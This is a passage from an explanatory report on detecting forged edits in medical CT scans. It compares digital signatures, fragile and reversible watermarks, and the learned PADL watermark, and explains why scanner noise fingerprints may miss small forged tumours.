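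Mirsky and colleagues found no medical product that used watermarks, and suggested that hospitals may avoid them because the added noise could harm diagnosis.

Bartolucci, Masi and Lisanti (2024), in *Perturb, Attend, Detect and Localize (PADL)*, train a network to design the hidden signal. For an image $x$, the protected version is

$$x^p = x + \alpha\,\Delta(x)$$

where the pattern $\Delta(x)$ is different for every image and $\alpha = 0.03$ limits its strength. A second network tries to recover the pattern, and uses what it finds to judge whether someone has edited the image and to map where. A protective perturbation is meant to spoil the edit, whereas this one only has to be disturbed by it. PADL therefore doesn't need to exploit the weaknesses of a particular editor, and its training passes no gradients through one.

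Bartolucci and colleagues trained PADL on small photographs of faces, 128 by 128 pixels, using a single GAN editor. They also tested it on faces edited by five other GAN and diffusion models. It classified at least 97% of images correctly for four of these models and 91% to 93% for DiffAE, which made the subtlest changes. It was about 86% accurate on landscapes. Its maps of the edited areas were less reliable for diffusion models than for GANs.

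The image-specific pattern also makes it harder to pass off an unprotected image as protected. When Bartolucci and colleagues tried to copy the fixed pattern of an earlier method onto unprotected images, that method's detector accepted about 98% of them as protected, while PADL accepted less than 3%.

Nobody appears to have tested PADL on scans. A small lesion would be a harder test because the signal would remain intact across nearly all of the slice. The subtlest edits in the study, made by DiffAE, changed about 6% of the pixels, while CT-GAN changes less than 0.4% of a slice.

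Ordinary processing also reduced PADL's accuracy. When Bartolucci and colleagues trained it without JPEG compression or added noise, its accuracy was 50% on compressed images and 49% on noisy ones, no better than guessing, because it classified harmless processing as manipulation. Training on both raised accuracy to 95% and 100%, but the same model's accuracy was only 72% on blurred images and 74% on images that had lost resolution. Routine processing in a hospital could therefore set off many false alarms.

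| Method | How precisely it locates a change | After lossless conversion | After lossy compression | Effect on the pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICOM signature | To one file, often one slice | Valid if software can rebuild the signed data exactly | Breaks | None |
| Fragile watermark | To a small block | Survives | Breaks | Small and permanent |
| Reversible watermark | To a small block, in some designs | Survives | Breaks, and the original is lost | Removed before reading |
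| PADL | To an approximate region | Survives | Can survive if trained for it | Larger and permanent |

For scans that stay within a hospital, signatures are the best of these methods because they don't change the pixels. A reversible watermark could also show where a scan was edited, but every viewer would need software to remove the watermark.

### Scanner noise as a fingerprint

Signatures and watermarks can't help with a scan that never had one, such as most archived scans. Investigators examining ordinary photographs can sometimes use the camera's noise instead. Each point on a camera's sensor is slightly more or less sensitive than its neighbours, which leaves the same faint pattern in every picture the camera takes. Software can estimate this pattern from many of the camera's pictures and check whether a new picture contains it.

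Mirsky and colleagues found that such methods do not work on CT without adaptation. A camera's sensor records each pixel more or less directly, but a CT scanner calculates each pixel from X-rays that have crossed the body at hundreds of angles, so the quirks of one detector spread across the slice. The noise also changes if the technician chooses a smoother image or thicker slices, even when the measurements are the same.

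Fingerprinting scanners may still be workable. Mirsky and colleagues cite a 2014 study that identified CT scanners from their noise, and a 2017 study that combined the noise with traces of the reconstruction software. Such a fingerprint could help show that someone had replaced a whole scan with one from another machine.

A small edit would be much harder to find. Suppose a scanner's fingerprint has a correlation of 0.02 with the noise in its scans. Chance alone typically produces a correlation of about $1/\sqrt{N}$ over $N$ independent pixels. That is 0.002 for a slice of 512 by 512 pixels, so the fingerprint stands out clearly. But it is 0.016 for the 4,096 voxels that CT-GAN generates, which is almost as large as the fingerprint's correlation. Software could therefore confirm which scanner made the scan and still miss the forged tumour.
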